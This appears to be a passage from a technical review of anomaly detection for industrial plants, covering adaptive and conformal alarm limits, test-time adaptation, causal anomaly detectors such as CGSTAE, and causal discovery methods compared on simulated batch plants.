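Conformal calibration sets a limit by ranking scores, so it doesn't need to assume a Gaussian distribution. The software stores the scores of n normal samples and gives each new sample a p-value:

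p = (1 + number of stored scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

A new score higher than all 99 stored scores has a p-value of 0.01. Raising an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less gives a false alarm rate of at most 1% if the scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A change of regime breaks this condition because the new scores tend to be higher than the stored ones.

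In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) give each stored score a weight between 0 and 1 and replace the counts in the formula with total weights. Suppose there are 100 stored scores from an old regime and 100 from the current one, and the new score is below 10 of the current scores but above all the old ones. If every stored score has weight 1, p is 11/201, or 0.055. If the old scores have weight 0 instead, p is 11/101, or 0.109, and the sample looks more ordinary.

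The false alarm rate then satisfies

false alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1)

where α is the intended rate, wᵢ is the weight of stored score i, and W is the total weight. The term dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if score i and the new score swapped places. It is zero if the swap makes no difference, so scores from a different regime should have little weight. Nobody can calculate dᵢ for a real plant, so the method has to learn the weights indirectly. In normal operation, correct p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After every ten samples, the software measures how far the latest p-values are from an even spread and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap.

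Martinez Gil and colleagues applied this method to the errors of pretrained forecasting models on seven collections of single-variable time series. With one forecaster, the average false alarm rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for conformal calibration with a fixed set of scores and 12.3% for a Gaussian limit. Each figure uses the threshold that gave the best detection score on labelled test data, which a plant would not have. The rates also varied widely between collections.

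They also simulated a signal whose mean either wandered or jumped by one standard deviation every 500 samples. The learned weights gave more accurate p-values than a fixed set of 100 scores or equal weights on the latest 2,000 scores. However, they defined the correct p-value relative to the current mean, so every jump counted as normal and a method could not be penalized for adapting to a fault.

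On real series, the method detected the start of an anomaly but then, Martinez Gil and colleagues write, "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. In a plant, however, a lasting fault would set off alarms when it began, and the alarms would then stop while the damage continued. An operator who dismissed the first alarms might get no others.

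### Limits that follow the errors

Adaptive limits for plant data date back to at least 2020. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) uses one neural network to predict sensor readings and a much smaller one to predict the size of the next error from recent errors. The limit is the predicted error plus a constant, so it rises when errors have been growing. A median filter covering about a minute keeps brief spikes from raising it.

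Abdelaty and colleagues argue that adjusting the limit is not enough if the model of normal operation is out of date. One SWaT water-quality sensor, for example, read between 251 and 272 in the training data and between 168 and 267 in the test data. Their detector, DAICS, therefore lets a technician mark an alarm as false, then retrains the last layers of its network on a batch of 32 samples that includes the false alarm. Retraining takes about 0.4 seconds on SWaT.

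This step reduced false alarms from 1,251 to 645 on SWaT and from 684 to 226 on WADI. On SWaT, the technician would still have had to deal with 6.6 false alarms an hour. Ignoring alarms that lasted less than 20 seconds cut this to about one an hour, but the number of attacks detected fell from 33 to 28 out of 36. The technician's verdicts presumably came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment assumes that every verdict is correct. A technician who wrongly dismissed a real attack would train the network to accept it.

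### Retraining after a detected change

In a separate paper on compressor vibration, Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) recommend running a change detector alongside the anomaly detector. When the change detector finds a new regime, the system suspends anomaly decisions, retrains on data from that regime and then resumes. If the plant records changes to its process parameters, those records can trigger the retraining instead. Their experiments test the anomaly detector but not this procedure.

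The main drawback of retraining is the time without monitoring. Zhang and colleagues used about 11 hours of data to train each of their coal mill models, and a plant that needed as much data after every regime change would have no working detector for that long. If a fault occurred during those hours, the new model would also treat it as normal. Zhang and colleagues' recursive cointegration analysis avoids the pause within a regime by updating after each normal sample.

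Kermenov, Nabissi and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection and Concept Drift Adaptation for Dynamic Systems*, tried to distinguish program changes from anomalies on an industrial robot arm. One detector uses the positions and torques of all six joints to detect whether the robot is running a new program. If it is, both detectors retrain. If not, the other detector compares a joint's torque with a recording from healthy operation.

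The researchers trained the system on less than four minutes of data. The program detector flagged the new program in 12 of 67 windows, and one flagged window would have been enough to trigger retraining. It flagged none of the windows in which the researchers had artificially raised one joint's torque by 10%, but the torque check found that fault.

The test included only one fault size, though. A much larger torque increase could look like a new program, in which case the system would retrain on the faulty data and raise no fault alarm. The method works only if every fault changes the readings less than every new program does, or changes them in a way that does not trigger the program detector.

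### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates the model on the unlabelled data it is scoring. The aim, according to *When Normality Shifts* (2026), is to learn new normal patterns while keeping anomalies out of the updates. M2N2, a 2024 method, subtracts a moving average from the readings and updates the model on samples it judges normal. According to *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026), this lets it track slow shifts.

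M2N2 learns nothing from the samples it flags, but after a change of regime those may be the most informative ones, because many of them are false alarms. CANDI tries to recover them in five steps:

1. An autoencoder reconstructs each window of ten consecutive samples. The software flags the window if its reconstruction error is above a limit set on normal validation data.
2. Some of the validation windows are also over that limit. These are known false positives, and the software stores the autoencoder's compressed representation of each one.
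3. For every flagged window in the live data, the software measures the distance between its representation and the nearest stored one, allowing for the spread and correlation of the normal representations. If the distance is very small, it treats the window as a false positive.
4. It also selects some unflagged windows that resemble validation windows with middling scores.
5. It uses the selected windows to train a small module that adjusts the autoencoder's input and output. The autoencoder itself stays frozen.

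Flagged windows from a regime that looks nothing like the old false positives would fail the third step, so the update would not use them. The method therefore suits moderate shifts better than a completely new way of running the plant.

The table shows the F1 on SWaT, where the limit is the one that flags the given share of normal validation windows.

| Share flagged in validation | No adaptation | M2N2 | CANDI |
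|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.291 | 0.711 | 0.752 |
| 1% | 0.287 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| 5% | 0.291 | 0.636 | 0.624 |

Both methods raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 and AUPRC from 0.72 to 0.77–0.78. These ranking gains are much smaller than the F1 gains, so much of the benefit probably came from bringing normal scores back below the old limit. *CANDI* does not compare adaptation with only moving the limit, and it lists as a limitation that the method updates the model's parameters but not its thresholds.

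Selecting false positives did not help on SWaT at the 5% limit. The small module reached an F1 of 0.64 when it learned from every unflagged window, and 0.62 with the selected ones. When the researchers kept the selection but let the updates change the whole autoencoder, F1 fell to 0.22, the same score as flagging everything. They suggest that such updates alter the compressed representations, so distances to the stored false positives stop being meaningful.

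CANDI's advantage over M2N2 was clearer on data from computer servers. On one server, AUROC rose from 0.72 without adaptation to 0.77 with M2N2 and 0.87 with CANDI. But the researchers chose the five servers they tested because their data had shifted noticeably, so the results overstate the gain to expect on a server picked at random. On a broader benchmark of 200 multivariate series, CANDI's average AUROC was 0.75 and M2N2's was 0.74, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.38.

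About 10% of the supposed false positives on one server and 25% on another were real anomalies. Anomalies made up only 4% and 5% of those servers' test data, so they were overrepresented in the selection. On the first server, CANDI trained on 675 of the 943 anomalous samples, across the flagged and unflagged windows it selected. Its AUROC still improved, perhaps because a small module can't learn to reconstruct every anomaly. A fault that lasted for weeks would give the module far more opportunity to learn to reconstruct it.

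### Updates that use only normal data

If contamination were the only problem, updating a detector only on normal samples would always help. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the labels in the test data to exclude anomalies from the updates. No plant would have these labels, but using them separates the effect of choosing the wrong samples from other causes of failure.

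They compared this ideal selection with a frozen autoencoder and with a practical rule that updates on samples that score below the 95th percentile of validation scores. Nine groups of datasets, four optimizer settings and five random seeds gave 180 comparisons. They counted a rise in AUPRC of more than half a percentage point as an improvement.

The practical rule improved detection in 27 of the 180 cases. The ideal selection improved it in those 27 and in 63 others, and neither improved it in the remaining 90. Selection rules modelled on M2N2 and CANDI showed a similar pattern in a smaller test, although the proportions differed.

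The ideal selection raised AUPRC by an average of 12 percentage points on SWaT and 33 points on PUMP. It made almost no difference on three of the nine datasets, and it lowered AUPRC by 9 points on Daphnet, a dataset from wearable sensors.

The updates reduced reconstruction error, their objective, in every setting tested, so poor training alone does not explain the failures. Better reconstruction improves the ranking only if errors fall more on normal samples than on anomalies. A network that learns to reconstruct a new regime may also become better at reconstructing faults.

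However, AUPRC does not depend on where the alarm limit is set. In some of the 90 cases, adaptation may still have reduced false alarms at a fixed limit by lowering all the scores together. Mao and colleagues show that adaptation often fails to improve ranking, but this does not settle whether it keeps the alarm rate under control.

### Learning a slow fault as normal

Every method in this section can treat a slow fault as a change in normal operation. Suppose a developing fault makes a sensor drift by 0.1 standard deviations a day. The original limits are 2.58 standard deviations either side of the mean, which flags 1% of normal samples. Software re-centres the limits weekly on the average of the past week's readings.

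| Day | Total drift, in standard deviations | Flagged by fixed limits | Flagged by re-centred limits, just before the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 12% | 6% |
| 28 | 2.8 | 59% | 6% |
| 56 | 5.6 | over 99% | 6% |

With fixed limits, the fault is obvious within a month. With weekly re-centring, the share of flagged samples climbs from 1.5% to about 6% during each week and then drops back, however far the sensor has drifted. An operator would probably dismiss this as a slightly noisy detector.

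Leaving flagged samples out of the weekly average barely helps, because most of the drifting samples are within the limits at any given time. It raises the peak share of flagged samples from 6% to about 7.5%. Subtracting a moving average, as M2N2 does, has a similar effect. With one reading a minute and a decay rate of 0.9999, the slowest that the CANDI paper tests for M2N2, the moving average lags about seven days behind the sensor. The corrected reading would settle about 0.7 standard deviations from its usual value.

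Retraining can also let a fault into the training data all at once. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list unsafe retraining as one way this happens. They trained 11 kinds of detector on normal SWaT data, then trained them again after adding a small number of attack samples labelled as normal.

Adding attack samples equal to only 1% of the normal training data more than halved the F1 of several of the best detectors. Methods that compare each sample with its nearest neighbours in the training data were among the worst affected, because a single stored attack sample makes similar attacks look normal. PCA, a one-class support vector machine and two other simple methods lost little F1, although they had scored lower on clean data. Performance on clean data was therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector would withstand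 contamination.

Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so the training and test data often contained samples from the same attacks. This would be a flaw in an ordinary benchmark, but it resembles a plant retraining during a fault that then continues. They also set each limit using clean, labelled data that included attacks, so a plant without such data could do worse. PCA's resistance would not last if the fault filled the whole training window, as the sensor drift eventually does.

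A cap on the total adjustment would limit the damage. For example, the software could re-centre the limits automatically until they had moved three standard deviations from their original position, then wait for an engineer's approval. The drifting sensor would reach that cap on day 35, but so would harmless wear at the same speed. The engineer would therefore still need maintenance records or an inspection to decide whether to approve the change.

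## How does a causal anomaly detector work, and why should it raise fewer false alarms?

Keeping a detector up to date means repeatedly deciding whether a change in the readings is a fault. A causal anomaly detector is meant to require fewer of these decisions. It learns how each variable responds to its direct causes and raises an alarm when that response changes.

In a causal graph, a variable's direct causes are its parents. The pump's load L acts on its flow F, so L is the parent of F. If the graph has no loops and every common cause has a sensor, the joint distribution of the readings splits into one factor per variable:

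P(x₁, …, x_d) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x_d | parents of x_d)

For the pump, this gives P(L, F) = P(L) · P(F | L). L has no recorded parents, so its factor is P(L).

A causal detector should raise fewer false alarms because a change of regime usually alters a few inputs, while a fault breaks a mechanism. When the load setpoint moves, P(L) changes but P(F | L) does not, so the check on F − 2L kept its 1% false alarm rate. A leak just before the flow meter changes P(F | L) but not P(L), so the same check catches it.

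The factors also help to locate the fault. Suppose the liquid then passes through a steam heater, whose outlet temperature depends on the flow. After the setpoint change, load, flow and temperature all move, but flow is normal for the load and temperature is normal for the flow. After the leak, the temperature rises, but it is still normal for the reduced flow. Only the flow is abnormal given its parent, the load, so the engineer knows where to look.

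### Why the direction of the arrow matters

P(F) · P(L | F) describes the same joint distribution, but *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that changing one physical mechanism tends to alter many of the factors in a non-causal factorization.

The pump example shows this if the noise e in the flow has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. In training, an unusually high flow is then partly due to noise, so the best estimate of the load from the flow lies between the value the flow implies and the average load of 50. At a flow of 130, the estimate is 57.5. After the setpoint moves to 65, however, the average load is 65 and the average flow is 130. A 99% limit on the load given the flow then flags about 32% of normal samples, whereas a 99% limit on the flow given the load still flags 1%.

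With the original noise of 1, the wrong direction raises the false alarm rate only to about 1.3%. A causal detector therefore improves little on PCA's squared prediction error (SPE) for the simple pump. It helps more when variables are loosely related or the training data contain coincidental correlations.

The correlation between load L and ambient temperature A is such a coincidence. A check on load and temperature together flagged 99.8% of normal samples after high-load operation moved to the night. In the causal graph, A is not a parent of flow F, so temperature does not affect the score for the flow. If the detector scores L and A separately, the night with a load of 60 and a temperature of 15 raises no alarm.

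Some false alarms remain because the new schedule also moves the averages of L and A. The separate limits on L and A, together with the check on the flow, still flag about 45% of normal night samples. To flag only 1%, the detector would have to ignore the distributions of L and A and check only the flow.

### The premise about which factors change

The argument assumes that small changes in a plant's data distribution usually affect only some of its causal factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* states this assumption in general form as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses the hypothesis to help find the direction of causal links.

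A change of regime and a fault may each alter only one or two factors, so sparsity alone cannot distinguish them. An anomaly detector must also assume that permitted changes affect the inputs and faults affect the mechanisms. An engineer would have to check this assumption for each plant. A new setpoint fits it, but a retuned controller does not, because retuning is a permitted change to a mechanism.

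### From factors to an alarm

Heppel, Gerhardus and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Causal Information for Multivariate Timeseries Anomaly Detection*, build a detector on a definition that Yang, Zhang and Hoi proposed in 2022. A sample is anomalous if at least one variable departs from its regular causal mechanism. The detector works in four steps:

1. An algorithm estimates the causal graph from normal data.
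2. For each variable, the software fits a model of its distribution given its parents. This is either a neural network or a kernel density estimate, which adds up a small bump of probability around each training sample.
3. Each new value receives a score, the negative logarithm of its probability density given its parents. Unlikely values have high scores.
4. The highest score of any variable becomes the score of the whole sample.

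Because the detector takes the highest score, one broken mechanism is enough to raise an alarm, but the control limit has to account for the number of variables. If each of 52 independent variables has a limit that 1% of normal samples exceed, about 41% of normal samples will exceed at least one limit. Reducing that total to 1% requires a limit of about 3.7 standard deviations on each variable, compared with 2.6 when checking a single variable.

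Heppel and colleagues also score variables that have no parents, using their ordinary distributions. On the pump, this brings back the load check, which flags 66% of normal samples after the setpoint moves. This follows from the definition, since a new setpoint changes L's distribution. Han, Absar and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series*, define anomalies as interventions on exogenous variables, which are influences from outside the recorded system. By that definition too, an operator who raises an unrecorded setpoint causes an anomaly.

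The simplest remedy is to record the setpoint and make it the parent of the load L. The detector then scores L − setpoint, which stays near zero after a permitted move to 65. If a control fault drives the load to 70 while the setpoint is still 50, the detector flags 92% of samples. It should not score the setpoint, because the operators chose it.

### Faults that leave the mechanisms intact

Without a recorded setpoint, the causal graph does not help distinguish the control fault that drives the load to 70 from a deliberate load increase, because in both cases the flow follows the load as usual and only the factor P(L) changes. The engineer has to either score L and accept false alarms at every new setpoint, or ignore L and miss the control fault.

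A faulty load sensor raises an alarm on the flow, even though the flow meter is working properly. The true load causes the flow, and the load sensor only measures that load. For this reason, *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, a 2026 paper, treats faulty measurements and changed mechanisms as separate kinds of root cause.

Heppel and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a graph helps less with variables that have no causes among the other sensors. They simulated six variables and corrupted 10% of the test samples. In one test, they altered readings of a variable whose only cause was its own previous value, without letting the error spread, as when a sensor fails. In another, they altered a variable that was influenced by one other variable and influenced no others.

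Heppel and colleagues measured average precision, on which a random ranking would score about 0.10. For the sensor-like errors, kernel estimates scored 0.470 with the true graph and 0.514 without a graph. For the driven variable, they scored 0.429 with the true graph and 0.226 without it. The neural version scored higher than the kernel version with the true graph, but its results without links were not reported, so the kernel figures are the fairer comparison of detection with and without the graph.

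### Permitted changes that break a mechanism

If maintenance staff replace the pump with a slightly more efficient model, the relation might become F = 2.1L + e. At a load of 65, the flow would then be 6.5 noise standard deviations above the old prediction. As with the thicker liquid, a detector that scores F given L would flag almost every normal sample until somebody refits the relation. The causal graph would still be correct, because L would remain the only parent of F.

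Methods that look for root causes can make the same mistake. The method in *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues, 2026) searches for variables whose causal coefficients differ between a normal and an anomalous period. If an engineer labelled the weeks after the replacement as anomalous, the method would identify the flow as the root cause because of the change from 2 to 2.1. It finds which mechanism has changed, but someone has to decide whether the change is a fault.

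A mechanism can also seem to change when only its inputs have changed. Suppose the flow levels off slightly at high loads, so that F = 2L − 0.02(L − 50)² + e. Around the training setpoint of 50, the curve is hard to see, and a straight line leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 1.22 instead of 1. At a load of 65, the line overestimates the flow by 4 units on average, which is more than three standard deviations. P(F | L) has not changed, but the detector was fitted only to loads near 50. The factorization guarantees that the true mechanism carries over to the new regime, but the fitted model may be wrong there.

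### A detector built on time-lagged links

Feedback is also a problem because the factorization does not allow loops. A tank's level determines how far the controller opens the outlet valve, and the valve affects the level. Time lags remove this loop because the current valve position depends on the previous level, and the next level depends on the current valve position.

*Explainable Online Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems via Causal Discovery* (Meli, 2024) builds a simple detector on lagged links. The detector uses PCMCI, a causal discovery algorithm for time series, in two stages.

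In the first stage, PCMCI treats every variable at every earlier sample, up to a maximum delay, as a possible parent of each current reading. It removes any candidate that is independent of the reading once the strongest other candidates are held fixed. In the second stage, it retests each surviving link while holding fixed the other parents of the effect and the parents of the cause. This guards against links that appear only because both series change slowly. Meli assumes linear relations, so each test uses a correlation coefficient.

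The detector then keeps only links that are stronger than average. When new data arrive, it re-estimates each link's coefficient by least squares and compares it with the coefficient from normal operation. If the difference exceeds a limit, the detector counts the link as broken and raises an alarm. The engineer can start looking for the cause at the broken links.

Meli tested this on SWaT, the water treatment test bed, using data sampled about every three minutes. The causal graph took about 25 seconds to estimate and included 33 of the 51 variables. The detector had 100% precision and a 100% detection rate, while three neural networks had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.76. For every attack, the three variables with the most badly broken links included variables from the affected stages.

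The perfect score covers only nine attacks, because Meli left out those shorter than the sampling interval and tested only some of the rest. Meli also tuned the limits to maximize accuracy, which a plant without labelled attacks could not do. On Pepper, a humanoid robot, the same method had an F1 of 0.77, below the neural networks' 0.80 to 0.90, and about a third of its alarms were false.

The false-alarm test used the last 30% of SWaT's normal record, which comes from the same week as the training data, so it does not test how the detector handles a change of regime. PCMCI also assumes causal stationarity, meaning that the causal links stay the same throughout the record.

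The choice of coefficient would matter in such a test. Meli describes the coefficients as Pearson correlations, which depend on how much the inputs vary. If the pump runs more steadily in a new regime and the standard deviation of its load falls from 5 to 1, the correlation between load and flow falls from 0.995 to 0.89, although F still equals 2L plus the same noise. A constant leak of 6 units, however, leaves the correlation at 0.995. Comparing slopes instead would avoid the false alarm, but the detector would also need to check the average flow at a given load to catch the leak.

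A flow responds to its pump within seconds, so with one sample every three minutes, both changes appear in the same sample. PCMCI tests only for causes in earlier samples, so it can miss this link.

Several later detectors also raise alarms when learned causal links change, including *GCAD* (Liu, Gao and Jiao, 2025) and *CAAD* (Wang, Xu and Wen, 2026).

### CGSTAE, an autoencoder with a causal graph

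The causal graph spatial-temporal autoencoder (CGSTAE), a 2026 detector for industrial plants, uses a causal graph differently. It does not score each variable given its parents. It reconstructs a short window of readings, as an ordinary autoencoder does, and uses the graph to decide which variables can exchange information inside the network. Its designers train it in three steps:

1. An attention module, which computes how relevant each variable is to each other one, produces a correlation graph for every window of data. The graph changes from window to window. A recurrent network passes information along its links and learns to reconstruct the readings.
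2. The designers freeze the network and search for one fixed graph that still gives a good reconstruction and lies close to the changing correlation graphs. Where an expert has marked a link as present or absent, the search also pushes the fixed graph towards the expert's answer. Further terms favour few links and weights near 0 or 1.
3. They remove the attention module and retrain the rest of the network with the fixed graph.

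The trained detector computes two scores. T² measures how far the network's internal state is from its training average, and SPE adds up the reconstruction errors over the window.

The second step assumes that causal relations stay the same when the data distribution changes, and so treats any relation that stays the same as probably causal. A stable relation isn't necessarily causal, as the two thermometers in one tank show. A stable but non-causal link may not harm a detector, but the method can also keep unstable links.

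The search penalizes the absolute difference between the fixed graph and each correlation graph. If this were the only term, the best weight for each link would be its median over the training windows. A link with a weight of 0.9 in 60% of the windows and 0 in the rest would therefore get a weight of 0.9. The association between the pump's load and the weather held throughout the training weeks, so the median would keep it too. CGSTAE's designers acknowledge that the method needs enough variation in the data, and they use the expert graph to make up for any shortage.

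Even with a perfect graph, CGSTAE would not have the protection against false alarms that the factorization should provide. After a setpoint change, the load and flow entering the network are both higher, so the network's internal state will probably move away from its training average and raise T². PCA's T² produces the same false alarm on the pump.

### CGSTAE's results

The designers compared CGSTAE with seven other detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real air separation plant. Two are autoencoders without a graph. Three build a graph from the data, using Pearson correlation, transfer entropy (how much one variable's past helps to predict another's future) or attention. The other two, KDGCN and KG-GCBiGCN, use expert knowledge. In the table, DR is the detection rate and FAR is the false alarm rate.

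| Detector | Simulator DR | Simulator FAR | Simulator F1 | Plant DR | Plant FAR | Plant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.686 | 0.048 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 0.348 | 0.480 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.699 | 0.029 | 0.820 | 0.983 | 0.166 | 0.652 |
| Pearson graph | 0.598 | 0.026 | 0.746 | 0.875 | 0.095 | 0.710 |
| Transfer entropy graph | 0.646 | 0.037 | 0.782 | 0.895 | 0.062 | 0.784 |
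| Changing attention graph | 0.700 | 0.012 | 0.822 | 0.945 | 0.096 | 0.743 |
| KDGCN | 0.672 | 0.033 | 0.801 | 0.871 | 0.057 | 0.783 |
| KG-GCBiGCN | 0.692 | 0.045 | 0.814 | 0.988 | 0.081 | 0.793 |
| CGSTAE | 0.822 | 0.059 | 0.896 | 0.941 | 0.057 | 0.820 |

On the simulator, CGSTAE had the best detection rate and F1, but also the highest false alarm rate. It flagged 5.9% of normal samples, compared with 1.2% for the most similar method, the changing attention graph. At one sample every three minutes, that is about 28 flagged samples a day instead of six. The designers set each of the two control limits for a 1% false alarm rate, so the total should have been about 2% at most.

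F1 obscures this difference because 83% of the samples in the simulated test runs are faulty (each run has 960 samples, and the fault begins at the 161st). A detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 0.909, higher than that of any detector in the table. If only 1% of samples were faulty, the rates in the table would give CGSTAE an F1 of about 0.21 and the changing attention graph about 0.48.

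Some of CGSTAE's extra detections may reflect a looser alarm limit. For fault 3, it flagged 17.9% of faulty samples and 12.9% of normal ones, so it barely distinguished them. But a looser limit is unlikely to explain the result for fault 5, a sudden step, where the detection rate was 27.5% for the detector with the changing attention graph and 99.9% for CGSTAE. Faults 4 and 5 together account for about 40% of CGSTAE's average gain over that detector.

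All the simulated runs used one operating regime, so the experiment cannot show whether the causal graph prevents false alarms when the regime changes.

The results from the air separation plant give better support than those from the simulator. CGSTAE's false alarm rate was 5.7%, tied for the lowest, while the changing attention graph flagged 9.6% of normal samples with almost the same detection rate. The rates in the table imply that about 14% of the samples were faulty, so F1 reflects false alarms better here than on the simulator. All three faults were nitrogen blockages, and for the one the designers traced to its source, CGSTAE's graph led to the correct pressure sensor.

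The designers say the plain autoencoders raised false alarms because they neglect the relations between variables and so degrade over time. They also say these detectors' SPE limits were too low, which alone could have caused many of the false alarms. The alarm rule also differed. CGSTAE's general rule raises an alarm when either score exceeds its limit, but on this plant the designers required both to exceed their limits, which normally reduces false alarms.

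They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the plant data.

| Version of CGSTAE | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.941 | 0.057 | 0.820 |
| Random graph in place of the expert's | 0.968 | 0.106 | 0.737 |
| No expert graph | 0.972 | 0.141 | 0.683 |
| No term for stability across windows | 0.974 | 0.158 | 0.659 |

Removing the stability term nearly tripled the false alarm rate, so the term clearly matters on this plant. The result for the random graph is harder to interpret. A random graph gave fewer false alarms than no expert graph, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from restricting the network, whether or not the restriction is correct. The designers conclude that CGSTAE beats the other seven detectors even with a random graph, but four of them had higher F1 scores, between 0.743 and 0.793.

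The learned graphs agree with expert knowledge much better than the graphs from Pearson correlation or transfer entropy, and the designers also present this as evidence that the method finds real mechanisms. But the search had pushed the graph towards the expert's answers, which the other two methods did not have. For the air separation plant, the expert had marked four links as present and 49 as absent. A stronger test would hide some of these 53 answers during training and check whether the method recovered them from the data.

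## Can the causal graph of a plant be learned from its records?

A detector that scores each variable given its parents needs a causal graph. Experts can supply part of one, but for CGSTAE's graph of the air separation plant, the expert judged only 53 pairs of variables. Causal discovery is an attempt to estimate the rest from the plant's records.

### How the methods look for causes

Granger causality compares two forecasts of a variable. One uses only the variable's own past, and the other adds the past of a candidate cause. If the second forecast is significantly better, the candidate counts as a cause. The test can give a false result when it leaves out a common cause. For example, an impurity in the raw material might raise a reactor's temperature at once and the pressure drop across a filter ten minutes later. The temperature then helps to forecast the pressure drop, although neither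 affects the other. Sampling must also be fast enough that causes appear in earlier samples than their effects.

Methods based on conditional independence remove the link between two variables if they are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. PC, the classic example, can then determine the direction of some remaining links. If impurity and temperature are independent but become related once product quality is held fixed, both must act on quality. Other directions stay undecided, because a chain running from valve to heater to reactor implies the same independences as the reverse chain. PCMCI, which Meli used, adds time order, and PCMCI+ also tests for causes within the same sample. These methods assume faithfulness, which means that effects along different paths never cancel and make two linked variables look independent.

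Other methods fit an equation for each variable given its possible parents. Score-based methods rate whole graphs by how well the equations fit, with a penalty for complexity. DYNOTEARS does this with linear equations. *SpaceTime* (Mameche, Cornanguer and colleagues, 2025) uses flexible curves and gives the best score to the graph that needs the fewest bits to store the curves and the data's deviations from them.

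Function-based methods such as VARLiNGAM infer the direction of a causal link from the noise. If the relation is linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the residual is independent of the predictor only when the regression runs from the true cause to its effect. For the pump, load and noise are both Gaussian, so the residual is independent of the predictor whether load predicts flow or flow predicts load, and the direction cannot be identified this way.

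All of these methods assume, in their standard forms, that the record contains every common cause.

### What a controller hides

Suppose back pressure in the pipe reduces the pump's flow by a varying amount D, so that F = 2L − D + e. D has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise e still has a standard deviation of 1. A controller holds the flow at 100 by setting the load to 50 + D/2, with a random error of 0.2.

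The load L still causes the flow F, but their correlation is now only about 0.015, while the correlation between L and the back pressure D is 0.999. The PC algorithm first tests each pair without holding any other variable fixed. With fewer than about 17,000 independent samples, it will usually remove the link between L and F. It will also usually remove the link between D and F, because their correlation is zero. That leaves only the link between L and D, which are related only through the controller.

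With D held fixed, L and F have a correlation of 0.37, which could be detected with a few dozen samples. But the PC algorithm deletes the link between them before it can run that test. If the plant has no sensor for D, the test can't be run at all.

A detector built on this graph would treat the flow as having no parents and staying within about 2.8 units of 100. If the operators switch to manual control and leave the load at 50, the flow starts to vary with the back pressure, and the detector flags about 78% of normal samples.

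### Missing, averaged and noisy readings

Few plants record the purity of every delivery, the weather or the crew on duty, yet these can affect many sensors at once. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* includes such unrecorded influences in its simulated plants. In the standard set-up, at least 189 of the 190 pairs of recorded variables share an unrecorded cause.

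A process historian, the database that stores a plant's readings, normally keeps averages over fixed intervals. Averaging can put a cause and its effect into the same sample and hide how the cause changed within the interval. A variable that closely follows a true cause may then seem to carry extra information about the outcome. In the benchmark, a linear test could not rule out 9% of the wrong candidates on data averaged over 32 time steps, compared with 2% on data averaged over four.

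Sensor error causes a similar problem. Suppose the motor current of the pump without a controller equals the load plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a given load, flow and current are independent. If the load sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, its reading still has a correlation of 0.98 with the true load. But at a given reading, flow and current have a correlation of 0.62, so the algorithm keeps a false link between them.

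### A test on simulated batch plants

The benchmark measures how much these difficulties matter. Its simulated plants run the same recipe many times, and the methods have to find which recorded variables directly affect one target, such as product quality. The wrong candidates include variables that affect the target only indirectly, variables that respond to it, and variables that only share a hidden cause with a true cause. The benchmark has 1,190 plants, ten for each of 119 configurations, usually with 20 recorded variables and one to four direct causes.

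The benchmark tests eight methods, including those already described, plain correlation over several time lags, and DoubleML, which estimates the effect of each candidate's past on the target after removing what all the other variables can explain.

Each method returns a list of suspected causes. The lift is the share of correct entries in that list, divided by the share in a randomly chosen list. The table also shows how often the first entry was a true cause, with an empty list counting as a failure. The last two columns cover the 230 plants that have a faint signal, strong hidden causes and strong links upstream and downstream. In 130 of these plants, the causes also affect the target only in combination.

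| Method | Lift, all plants | True cause first, all plants | True cause first, combined difficulties | Empty list, combined difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.1 | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| Granger | 1.7 | 79% | 48% | 31% |
| PC | 2.3 | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| PCMCI+ | 5.3 | 78% | 41% | 31% |
| VARLiNGAM | 2.3 | 66% | 12% | 10% |
| DYNOTEARS | 7.3 | 28% | 1% | 99% |
| SpaceTime | 5.9 | 63% | 41% | 13% |
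| DoubleML | 5.5 | 67% | 19% | 67% |

The lists from correlation and Granger causality were barely better than random, mainly because they were so long, averaging about 17 candidates for correlation and 14 for Granger. Yet Granger's first candidate was right as often as PCMCI+'s, and keeping only Granger's top three raised its lift to 3.8. The results of DYNOTEARS also depended heavily on its threshold. With thresholds ten times lower, its first candidate was right on 85% of all plants, more often than for any other method in the table.

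With the difficulties combined, the best three methods ranked a true cause first on only 41% to 48% of plants. Each figure is uncertain by 16 to 23 percentage points either way, so the order of the three methods means little. Granger sometimes returned an empty list, but when it returned causes, the first was right about 70% of the time. An engineer looking for the cause of a bad batch can tolerate an empty list. It is a bigger problem for a detector, which must score a variable without parents against its own distribution, and this brings back the false alarms at every change of regime.

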